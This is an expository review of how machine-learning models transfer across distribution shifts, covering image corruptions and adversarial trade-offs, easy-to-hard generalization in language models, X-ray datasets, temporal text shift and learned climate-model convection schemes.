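Networks can classify images using either low or high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but a network still classified over 30% of them correctly. With only high frequencies left, people could hardly see anything, yet a network classified about 50% correctly. Ordinary training does little to make a network rely on the features that remain usable in bad weather.

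### Where the frequency account breaks down

Frequency does not fully explain the weakness in fog, because training on low-frequency noise did not fix it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise whose typical strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest.

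They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because so much of a photograph is low-frequency. But training on another kind of low-frequency change can help. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) took a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and trained it further on pictures with altered contrast. It improved in fog, frost and changed brightness, and its error on uncorrupted images stayed at 11.8%. They argue that training on fog-like noise fails because the noise destroys the normal statistics of an image. A change of contrast presumably leaves those statistics closer to normal.

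The contrast-trained network also improved on some kinds of noise but got worse on blur, although few people would call contrast and blur opposites. Further training the same starting network on noise and blur instead improved its performance on those corruptions but worsened it on uncorrupted images and low-frequency corruptions.

If two corruptions are picked at random, training a network on one will probably do little for its robustness to the other, and a trade-off isn't the usual outcome either. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained copies of one ImageNet network on different corruptions, such as noise, fog, contrast or defocus blur, and tested each copy on a range of others. In most cases the copy became robust only to the corruption it had trained on. The benefit spread in some cases, and adversarially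 trained networks again lost accuracy on low-contrast images.

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, looked for properties that explain a network's robustness across many shifts. One of their tests takes the waves that make up a picture and gradually replaces their strengths with those from another picture, while keeping each wave's position. The object usually stays recognisable, because edges depend mainly on where the waves line up. Sensitivity measures of this kind explained the robustness of some large pretrained models much better than accuracy on familiar images did. But no single measure was consistently best across shifts, and the evidence is correlational.

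The importance of position may also help explain why fog-like noise failed. The noise matched real fog in strength at each frequency, but its positions were random, so it lacked fog's structure.

### Training on more variety

AutoAugment is a set of varied image transformations that an algorithm selected to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, because the test corruptions included them, and trained a network with the rest. On CIFAR-10, this network was more accurate than an ordinarily trained one on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.6% in fog, from 82.3% to 95.3% in low contrast, and from 67.7% to 78.3% under shot noise. It also rose slightly on uncorrupted images.

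The exception was pixelation, where accuracy fell by 2.5 points, and on ImageNet accuracy also fell slightly under zoom blur. The noise-trained networks still did much better under noise. Yin and colleagues' heat maps show that the AutoAugment network was less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies, so varied augmentation moved some of the weaknesses to frequencies that the standard corruptions affect less.

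The benefit of variety also depends on whether the training set includes a corruption similar to the one being tested. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested on that one. Accuracy on shot noise rose to 93.4%, but the training set still contained other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog, which resembled none of the training corruptions as closely, rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, whereas training on noise alone had lowered it.

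Another approach is to accept the trade-off in each network and combine two networks with opposite weaknesses. Saikia and colleagues averaged the predictions of one network made robust to high-frequency corruptions and another made robust to low-frequency ones. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, their best pair had an average error of 25.9% on corrupted images, compared with 39.1% for a pair that both used the same general-purpose augmentation. On uncorrupted images, the best pair's error was higher, at 11.7% compared with 10.9% for the other pair.

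Most of that gain came from the extra training data. When both networks in a pair trained on noise, blur and contrast, the pair's error was 29.0%. Splitting the same treatments between two specialists only reduced it to 28.4%. The remaining 2.5 points came from a technique that smooths the first layer's response to an image.

The combination also worked on photographs of real bad weather. Together, the full ImageNet versions of the two specialists, adapted to road scenes, had error rates of 17.7% in fog and 10.6% in snow. A network with standard augmentation had error rates of 26.3% in fog and 21.5% in snow, and a pair with varied augmentation but no specialisation had 19.0% and 13.5%. The specialists also did slightly better in clear weather.

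### Perturbations that no classifier can resist together

For some pairs of perturbations, no amount of variety in training would make a classifier robust to both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for two kinds of attack on a simple artificial task. One can change every feature of an input by a tiny amount (an ℓ∞ perturbation). The other has a limit on the total change, but can apply all of it to one feature (an ℓ1 perturbation).

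Suppose every item has one strong feature, which is +1 for positive items and −1 for negative items 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. It also has 10,000 weak features, each of which averages +0.02 for positive items and −0.02 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum is a good guide to the label. The spread-out attack can change each feature by up to 0.04, and the concentrated attack has a total budget of 2. The accuracies, in percent, are:

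| Classifier uses | No attack | Spread-out attack | Concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

The concentrated attack can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can change the sum of the weak features, typically around 200, by only 2. The spread-out attack barely changes the strong feature, but its 10,000 tiny changes add up to 400, enough to move the sum of the weak features from 200 to −200.

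The theorem applies to every classifier, however it combines the features. None can average less than 50% error across the two attacks, the same error a classifier would get by labelling everything positive.

This is because the concentrated attack can flip the strong feature of the positive items, while the spread-out attack can raise each weak feature of the negative items by 0.04, so that it averages +0.02. Both groups then have a strong feature that usually suggests "negative" and weak features that suggest "positive". Their distributions are identical, so any rule that classifies more of one group correctly misclassifies correspondingly more of the other. The same argument works if the groups are swapped.

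A second theorem gives nearly the same result for spread-out changes and small rotations or shifts of an image. A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails when a rotation or shift moves that feature, and one that ignores the places the feature could move to is vulnerable to spread-out changes.

Tramèr and Boneh don't assume that real images behave like this artificial task, and the conflict was much milder in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against the spread-out attack had 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but 16.4% when the attacker could use whichever of the two attacks worked on each image. A network trained only against the concentrated attack had 66.2% accuracy under that attack and 53.1% when the attacker could choose. Training against both raised accuracy to 61.1% when the attacker could choose. Without any trade-off, it could have been as high as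 66.2%.

The loss of about 5 points is far smaller than it would be if robustness to one attack ruled out robustness to the other. Training against the concentrated attack also gave a good deal of protection from the spread-out one, though the reverse was not true.

Results were worse on handwritten digits, where a network trained against three types of attack reached only about 50% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them. This was partly due to the training method, which obscured the signals that the training attacks used to find errors but left the network vulnerable to other attacks.

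A network that resists two attacks separately may still be vulnerable to a combination of them. A CIFAR-10 network trained against both spread-out changes and rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

### When the answer should change

None of these perturbations changes the true label. The trade-off can be more severe when the opposite change does alter the label, such as when a 3 on a speed-limit sign becomes an 8. A classifier that gives the same answer after such a change is too invariant.

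*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that ordinary networks already fail to react to some relevant changes, in addition to their better-known fault of reacting to irrelevant ones. The researchers could alter the class-defining content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing the network's internal activity. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) then found that this insensitivity was worse in classifiers trained to resist small perturbations than in undefended ones.

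The cause is a mismatch between distance in pixels and difference in meaning. Adversarial training usually teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of the original. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. In another, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes the same total change as adding noise that people can't see. Any limit large enough to include that noise therefore also trains the network to keep answering "goldfinch" when shown the pineapple, while a smaller limit can leave it sensitive to the noise.

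To measure the effect, the researchers wrote a program that took a digit, found the most similar training image from another class, and copied parts of the difference into the digit. One of them also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, and the researchers compared the networks' answers with those labels.

When changing a few pixels made people see a different digit, an undefended network classified the image as the new digit 80% of the time, while five defended networks did so between 27% and 58% of the time. When the edits changed many pixels by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate was 51% for the undefended network and between 8% and 27% for the defended ones.

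One defence was mathematically proven to have an accuracy of at least 87% on the test set for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits, because the proof counted the original label as correct even when an edit changed which digit people saw.

Among adversarially trained networks, those that resisted larger meaningless changes did worse on meaningful edits. The training also hurt performance on edits larger than the changes it protected against. A network trained to resist changes of 0.3 had very little resistance at 0.4, while one trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on meaningful edits of 0.3 or more.

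Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem because they contain very robust features that predict the label without defining it. For example, in the standard handwritten-digit dataset, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel don't affect it much. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on rotated and shifted digits made networks trained to resist perturbations agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

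These measurements all come from images of digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because, in 2020, researchers couldn't make networks for more complex photographs robust enough to show the effect clearly. They expected the effect to appear in those networks once researchers could make them robust enough.

### Training against many attacks at once

Recent work has reduced but not removed these conflicts. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 21 types of attack, including spread-out and concentrated pixel changes and deliberately harmful versions of fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. In a preliminary experiment, they took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted spread-out changes, trained it briefly against one attack after another, and recorded how its accuracy changed under each.

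Training against pixel changes improved robustness to most fog-like and blur-like attacks, but training against most of those attacks reduced robustness to pixel changes. The gains and losses across the whole grid summed to −35.5 percentage points, so on balance the extra training did slight harm.

The starting point may explain some of this asymmetry. The network started out robust to pixel changes, so it could lose that robustness. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to forgetting, in which each round of training moves the network away from settings that worked for earlier attacks. A network that started out robust to fog might show a different pattern.

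Their remedy chooses one attack at each training step, favouring attacks that have recently improved the network without harming its performance against others, and occasionally trying those it has seldom chosen. This gave better overall robustness than picking attacks at random, and took little computation. If a better training schedule can recover some of the lost robustness, the losses can't all be due to a fundamental conflict like the one in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem.

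Other recent papers still treat the conflict as unresolved. *Generalist++* (2025) lists two persistent difficulties with adversarial training: lower accuracy on ordinary images and inconsistent robustness across types of pixel change. *S2O* (2026) reports record accuracy when an attacker can choose among three types of pixel change for each image. Weakness against any one type lowers this score, which cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging type alone.

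Earlier theoretical work proposed a trade-off between resisting adversarial changes and coping when a spurious correlation no longer holds. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies conditions under which this trade-off does not occur. These conditions depend largely on how well the different features separate the classes. The analysis covers a simplified form of adversarial training, and a full account of the standard form remains an open problem.

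### Models trained on web images

The networks in the early experiments were trained on fairly clean photographs. Many current vision models learn from huge collections of web images, which include many noisy, blurred and foggy ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection and easily found examples resembling the standard corruptions. They argue that these corruptions no longer count as a distribution shift for models trained on that collection.

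The training data then covers both noise and fog. A model could do well on both because it learned each one separately, so good performance on both is weak evidence about whether robustness to one carries over to the other.

Li, Klein and colleagues therefore designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models on these and on the standard corruptions. Scores on the standard corruptions had levelled off, while scores on the new distortions varied widely, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers. This is good evidence that some models can handle unfamiliar distortions, but the six don't form opposite pairs, so the results don't show whether the old trade-offs have disappeared.

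Web-scale training hasn't made models equally robust to all corruptions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that vision-language models were fairly robust to many common corruptions but more affected by noise, snow, motion blur, and defocus blur.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared three models trained on images paired with text. In a task that involved recognising people, one of the three, CLIP, held up under noise and was little affected by changes in contrast and brightness. Another, ALIGN, fell almost to chance under slight noise and also did badly when contrast or brightness changed by more than a moderate amount.

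Comparisons of existing models like these don't show what would happen if someone made CLIP more robust to noise. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also compares existing models, on nine perturbations including noise, fog, blur and contrast.

Further training may have side effects even in these models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Tu and colleagues of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions. In that study, sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image-processing network, and further training could weaken a model's useful tendency to rely on shape.

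## If training and test conditions are exchanged, does the result stay the same?

The result usually changes, though often partly because one test set is easier than the other. An exchange compares two models, one trained on A and tested on B, and the other trained on B and tested on A. The image experiments in the last section instead exposed the same network to two different corruptions.

### Hard tests and poor transfer

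Suppose two models get these accuracies, in percent. The figures are invented.

| Training data | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 82 |

Transfer works better from A to B than from B to A when each model is compared with one trained on the test distribution. On B, the model trained on A scores 80, 2 points below the 82 of the model trained on B. On A, the model trained on B scores 85, 10 points below the model trained on A. The raw transfer scores are in the opposite order because B is a harder test.

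The fair comparison is down each column, between two models on the same test. The first row is misleading because 13 of the 15 points the first model loses between A and B are the gap between the two same-condition scores. *Time Waits for No One!* (2021), a study of text from different periods, avoids this problem by fixing the test period and varying the training period. It also keeps the training sets for each task roughly equal in size, because a larger set would give an advantage.

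Evaluating a pretrained model requires a third reference point, its score before any further training. If the model scores 79 on B before training on A and 80 afterward, that training added only one point.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the same planning problems in three formats: ordinary language, a graph written as a list of connections, and computer code. The task is to find the shortest time in which someone could finish a set of steps when some of them can run in parallel. They trained each model on one format and tested it on all three. Models trained on graphs or code did well on that format but poorly on ordinary language. The difficulty of the language test explains some of this, since the smaller models got only about half the language problems right even after training on language.

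### Easy and hard questions

The largest set of exchanges for language models concerns difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used six datasets of questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and reasoning. They measured difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

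1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

If a model's ability θ equals a question's difficulty β, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Fitting this formula to a table of right and wrong answers estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Kordi and colleagues took the answers of more than 4,300 models per dataset from a public leaderboard.

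They sorted each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They then trained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Each pair of bins was therefore tested in both directions, with each bin used once for training and once for testing.

Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank in both directions as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on neighbouring bins, but the improvement faded quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made a model worse at easy questions than it was before training. Other datasets differed. Training on ARC, a set of school science questions, changed almost nothing at any difficulty. On grade-school mathematics,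 the Qwen models transferred moderately well, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

These comparisons use the untuned model as the baseline. Kordi and colleagues left out scores for training and testing on the same bin, because that would test a model on its own training questions. The nearest substitute is a model trained on a neighbouring bin. The untuned baseline also makes harm more likely to appear at the easy end. Most models already get the easiest questions right, so further training can lower their scores much more than it can raise them.

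The bins can also be small. The smallest dataset has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so a change of 4 percentage points is three questions. The broad pattern is unlikely to be chance, since it was similar in all seven models, but a single cell in the grid is weak evidence.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They tested models on hard questions and calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data they could get from easy data:

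(easy-trained score − untuned score) / (hard-trained score − untuned score).

Across four datasets, training on easy examples usually achieved 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard test questions that came from training on hard examples. For example, if the untuned model scores 40, easy training raises the score to 58 and hard training raises it to 60, then easy training achieves 18 of the 20 points, or 90%. This share fell as the difficulty gap between training and test questions widened. On college-level science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the benefit of hard training, and third-grade examples gave 57%.

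Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose a model scores 60 before training and 61 after training on either easy or hard data. Hase and colleagues' measure gives 100%, while Kordi and colleagues' grid shows a one-point gain and hardly any transfer. This may be what happened on ARC, where Hase and colleagues found no difference between easy and hard examples in the prompt. The choice of baseline can't explain the cases in which training made a model worse than its untuned version.

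The training methods also differed. Hase and colleagues got many of their results by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. Kordi and colleagues changed all of a model's parameters over five passes through the data, which gives the model more opportunity to lose skills. Still, when Hase and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead, the figure stayed between 70% and 100% on three of the four datasets.

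Kordi and colleagues put more weight on how each study measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues mainly used human measures, such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of these have little relation to how difficult questions are for language models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one mathematics dataset, but −0.08 in another. If a set of "easy" questions contains many that are hard for models, training on it is closer to training on a mixture of easy and hard questions, so good transfer to "hard" questions is to be expected. But human measures are still informative, because Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions became harder on every measure, even though the measures agreed poorly with one another.

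Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, took difficulty from the five levels of a competition-mathematics dataset. They used human-level supervision only for levels 1 to 3, and trained a second model to judge whether solutions were correct. The judging model remained useful on harder problems, and they used its scores as rewards for further training. These are accuracies in percent for models with 7 billion parameters:

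| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Solutions to problems of all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 |
| Easy solutions, then rewards from the judging model | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The last model beat the one trained on all difficulty levels, which supports the claim that easy supervision can be enough. But it scored almost 10 points higher than the first model on easy problems and only about 1 point higher (roughly three problems) on hard ones. The experiment has no model trained only on hard problems and tested on easy ones, so it covers only the shift from easy to hard.

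Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, looked at the other direction, using pairs of questions they wrote so that the harder one requires everything the easier one does and something more. Their consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it answered the hard one correctly. The score generally rose with the share of hard training data, though a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy data gave a higher score than hard data alone.

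Consistency is different from accuracy. Llama2-70B-Chat, one of the models tested, solved only 34.5% of the easy programming problems but had a consistency score of 74.7%, because when it did solve a hard problem, it could usually solve the accompanying easy one too. Hard training data could therefore make a model more consistent without improving its accuracy on easy questions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, discussed below, and other work on training data often examine which data is best overall, which is a separate question from whether transfer is equal in both directions.

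### Difficulty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, hard examples can be better to train on when they produce a mix of right and wrong answers, which has little to do with transfer. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used a method in which a model generates several answers to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

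In one experiment, models were trained on either the easiest or the hardest tenth of a grade-school mathematics dataset, judged by how often the model succeeded before training. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points on the ordinary test set after training on the hardest tenth and 8 after training on the easiest. The hard questions gave it something to learn from in 29.5% of training steps, compared with 7.8% for the easy ones. Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker, so even the easy questions often produced a mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from. It gained 40 points from the hardest tenth and 37 from the easiest.

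Pikus and colleagues also report that results on a much more difficult competition improved only with training on hard questions. The score rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, but the test has 15 questions, so the improvement is one more correct answer.

Some of the conflict disappears if difficulty is defined differently. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) calls a question easy if every attempt succeeds, hard if every attempt fails, and medium if the results are mixed. Under this definition, models trained with reinforcement learning learn mainly from medium questions. Many of Pikus and colleagues' "hard" questions must have been medium in this sense for at least part of the training, or the models couldn't have learned from them. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), medium programming problems gave the best balance of speed and generalisation.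 Training on easy ones risked overfitting, and hard ones produced too few rewards.

Other 2026 results depend on the task. *Chart-RL* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. Training on easy tasks lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard tasks raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that in a simulated household, a small model scored 8.7 points higher after training on hard tasks than on easy ones. In BabyAI, where a model follows instructions in a grid of rooms, training on easy tasks was about 1 point better. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. Training on very easy or very hard problems generally did worse than on a diverse mixture.

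The order of training matters too. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, training on easy tasks and then hard ones usually worked best. In the programming study, performance on medium and hard problems levelled off or fell slightly when training moved from medium problems to easier ones. Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their model solved 78.2% of problems in ordinary language after training on graphs and then language, compared with 43.1% in the reverse order and 69.8% with language throughout. But testing only in language favours the model that trained on language last, so a fair comparison of the two orders would also need their scores on graphs.

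### Mild and strong versions of one shift

It's hard to say exactly what changes between one difficulty level and the next. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) controlled the change directly by adding noise to handwritten digits or rotating them, then asked whether robustness to a mild shift carries over to a strong one, and vice versa.

Training on mild noise and testing on strong noise worked badly. Among small networks given ordinary training on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, those that did best at the fourth of ten noise levels averaged 77.8% accuracy at that level, 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. A much larger network did better at first, scoring 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8% at the same levels.

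Whether training on strong shifts made networks robust to milder ones depended on the kind of shift. Networks trained on both clean and very noisy digits were also robust to the levels of noise in between. Networks trained on both upright and steeply rotated digits didn't become robust to all smaller rotations, and at the mildest angles they could do worse than networks trained only on upright digits.

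Adding strong noise almost never produces a mildly noisy image, so overlap between the two kinds of image does not explain this result. A digit image in this dataset has 784 pixels. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 per pixel has a total size of about 22, give or take 1, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 has a total size of about 2.

However, the features that a network can use under strong noise are also available under mild noise. As in the earlier noise experiments, large shapes survive strong noise and are even clearer in mild noise, so a network that relies on them can handle both. Li and colleagues' pictures of which parts of an image influenced the answer fit this explanation. An ordinarily trained network relied on local detail, while one that did much better under the strongest noise relied more on overall shape.

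Rotation keeps all of a digit's strokes but moves them. If the training data has upright digits and digits turned by 80 degrees but none in between, a network can learn the two groups as separate sets of patterns, and a digit turned by 30 degrees may fit neither. Training on steep angles might also do harm because the network has to fit more shapes under the same ten labels, which could move the boundaries between upright digits.

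Li and colleagues' third dataset consisted of photographs with simulated low light. As with noise, training on moderately dark images gave robustness to milder darkness. But training on the darkest images made performance in mild darkness significantly worse and even reduced accuracy on clean images. All these experiments included clean images in the training data, so they didn't fully exchange training and test conditions. Without clean images, training on strong shifts would presumably give less robustness to mild ones.

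### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Hospital datasets differ in many ways at once, including patients, equipment and labelling, so it may not be possible to order them along a single axis. In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) looked for a property that would still predict which direction works better. They used five collections of chest X-rays, which give ten pairs and twenty directions.

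The property is how clearly the healthy and pneumonia images separate. A fixed network turns each image into 1,024 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Each point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance from the other points in its own class and b is its average distance from the points in the other class. The average score was 0.154 for Kermany, the most separable dataset, and 0.009 for PRF, the least separable, which comes from rural Bangladesh.

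Their rule is to train on the less separable dataset and test on the more separable one. It gave the better direction in all ten pairs when the models could also adapt to unlabelled images from the test hospital, and in eight pairs when they could not.

But the rule compares raw AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If one dataset is easier to classify, transfer towards it will look better whatever the training data. Average AUC ranged from 0.762 to 0.968 across test datasets, but only from 0.816 to 0.893 across training datasets. Hossain and colleagues say that the test dataset's separability alone predicts performance as well as their two-sided measure does.

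They also report that less separable datasets are better to train on, with a correlation of −0.922 between a dataset's separability and the average AUC when it is used for training. They suggest that a model can learn a cleanly separated dataset using a few narrow features, but has to learn broader features when the dataset is more mixed.

Much of that correlation could come from how the averages are calculated. Each dataset's average as a training set covers only the other four datasets as tests, so it leaves out that dataset's own test. Even if the choice of training dataset made no difference, NIH-RSNA, the easiest test, would average about 0.84, and PRF, the hardest, would average about 0.89. The correlation with separability would then be −0.934, very close to the observed one. Kermany's average of 0.816 is lower than expected under that assumption, so it may be a poor training set.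 Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and subtracting each test set's same-hospital score would be a natural next step.

### Earlier and later text

The asymmetry is clearer for shifts in time. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) trained models on text from single years and tested each one on every year. Performance declined roughly linearly as the gap between training and test years grew. Because some years are harder to predict than others, the paper compared each model's score with the average of all the models on the same test year.

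*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the loss in performance depended on direction as well as distance in time. Models did best on nearby years, but they did worse when trained on earlier text and tested on later text than the reverse. This pattern held in all the text collections the paper examined.

The likely reason is that later text still discusses earlier events, while earlier text can't contain names and events that didn't exist yet. For example, training data from 2024 includes plenty about the 2020 pandemic, but data from 2018 includes nothing about it. This resembles support inclusion, although some earlier topics and expressions disappear from later text.

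### Forecasting one direction from the other

A simple forecast for transfer from B to A takes the same-condition score on A and subtracts the drop measured for transfer from A to B. For the invented models at the start of this section, this gives 95 − 2 = 93. Their actual score is 85, because the drop from B to A is 10 points, not 2. Same-condition scores correct for the difficulty of the tests, but they don't show whether what a model learns from one condition is enough for the other.

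Knowing what kind of change separates the conditions helps predict whether the result will stay the same when they are exchanged. When the distance between conditions matters most, as it seems to with question difficulty, a large loss in one direction is a reason to expect a large loss in the other. When the features needed for one condition also work in the other, as features for strong noise do in mild noise, success from the first to the second is no reason to expect success in the opposite direction. The transfer exponents described earlier formalize this asymmetry. For the X-ray collections, the size of the difference in separability had no detectable relation to performance, so a measure of distance would not have helped.

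A team with a model trained on text from 2026 can't yet test it on text from 2027. It could test the model on text from 2025, but the result would probably be too optimistic, because transfer to the past is easier. To estimate the loss on future text, the team could instead train a second model on text from 2025 and test it on text from 2026.

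## Do models that cope with a warmer or wetter climate cope with a cooler or drier one?

Machine-learning components trained on a simulated warm climate have mostly also worked in a cooler one, while those trained on the cooler climate have failed in the warm tropics. River-flow models have done worse in dry conditions. In a large test in southeast Australia, applying a model fitted to wet years to dry ones increased its errors more than the reverse. Most of this evidence comes from swapping the training and test conditions rather than from testing one model under both shifts.

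### How a learned component fits into a climate model

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, typically 50 to 100 km wide, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. A cloud can be a few hundred metres across, too small for the model to simulate directly. The model instead uses a parameterization, a set of formulas that estimates the combined effect of small processes from the average conditions in a column. In convection, warm, moist air rises and produces clouds and rain. The formulas for convection use the temperature and humidity at each height to estimate how quickly convection heats or cools the air, and how quickly it moistens or dries the air, at each height.

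A learned component replaces these formulas in four steps:

1. Run a simulation with an existing convection scheme, or with a much more detailed cloud model, and save the inputs and outputs for many columns.
2. Train a model to predict the outputs from the inputs.
3. Insert the trained model into the climate model, where it receives the state of every column at every time step and returns the heating and moistening rates.
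4. Let the climate model add these rates to the effects of wind, radiation and so on, and calculate the next state.

Each step's output affects the next step's input, so small errors can push the simulated air into conditions that never occurred in training. A component that does well on saved data can therefore still fail inside a running climate model, and researchers usually test it both ways.

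### Training on 288 K and on 295 K

O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, trained a random forest to imitate a conventional convection scheme, so they always knew the correct output. A random forest averages the outputs of a set of decision trees, ten in this case. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a column of air, such as whether the air at a certain height is warmer than a certain value, to match it with a small group of similar training columns. It then returns that group's average output.

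The forest averages training examples that conserve energy and have no negative rainfall, so its predictions share these useful properties. But averaging also prevents the forest from continuing a trend beyond its training data. If convective heating keeps growing as the air warms, the forest's prediction stops growing once it reaches the warmest group of training columns.

The simulated planet was covered by ocean and had no seasons. Its control climate had an average surface air temperature of 288 K (15 °C). O'Gorman and Dwyer produced a warm climate of 295 K (22 °C) by making the atmosphere trap more heat. They trained one forest on 700,000 columns from the control climate and another on 700,000 from the warm climate, then tested each on new columns from its own climate. The control forest had an R² of 0.82 and the warm forest 0.77 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting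 the average), so the warm climate was a slightly harder test.

The forest trained on the warm climate worked much better in the control climate than the control forest did in the warm one. The control forest had no skill in the warm climate within about 25° of the equator, a band that covers 42% of a planet's surface. When O'Gorman and Dwyer ran it inside the climate model, the predicted changes in tropical rainfall were wrong and much too large, and the errors spread to other latitudes. The warm forest predicted convection in the control climate well everywhere except near the poles. When used in simulations of both climates, it estimated the difference in rainfall between them well and only slightly overestimated the warming high above the tropics.

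### Why the warm forest worked in both climates

A warm climate and a cooler one each include some temperatures that the other lacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average surface temperature ranges from 260 K at the poles to 300 K at the equator in the control climate, and from 267 K to 307 K in the warm one. The control climate then lacks the warmest 7 K of the warm climate's range, and the warm climate lacks the coldest 7 K of the control's. Judged by temperature alone, the gap is the same size in both directions.

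The difference comes from how much convection occurs in the conditions missing from each forest's training data. The control forest lacks examples of the warm tropics, where convection is strong and produces most of the rain. The warm forest lacks examples of the coldest polar air, where convection does so little that even a bad prediction causes only a small error. In the terms of the earlier theory section, the support of the warm data includes the part of the control data that matters for this task.

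Temperature also changes slowly with latitude near the equator, so warming makes a wide band of the tropics hotter than anything in the control climate. O'Gorman and Dwyer estimated the edge of this band as the latitude where the warm climate is, on average, as warm as the hottest part of the control climate. Their estimate was 19° near the surface and 24° in the middle of the atmosphere, close to where the forest trained on the control climate failed. Towards the poles, temperature changes faster with latitude and varies more over time, so the training data cover a wider range of cold temperatures.

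They then tested the explanation by training a forest only on the parts of the warm climate more than 25° from the equator. It failed in the warm tropics, as expected, but performed well in the control tropics. Tropical columns in the cooler control climate resemble higher-latitude columns in the warm climate, with similar surface temperatures and tropopause heights (the tropopause is the top of the layer where most weather happens), but the control climate has no columns like those in the warm tropics.

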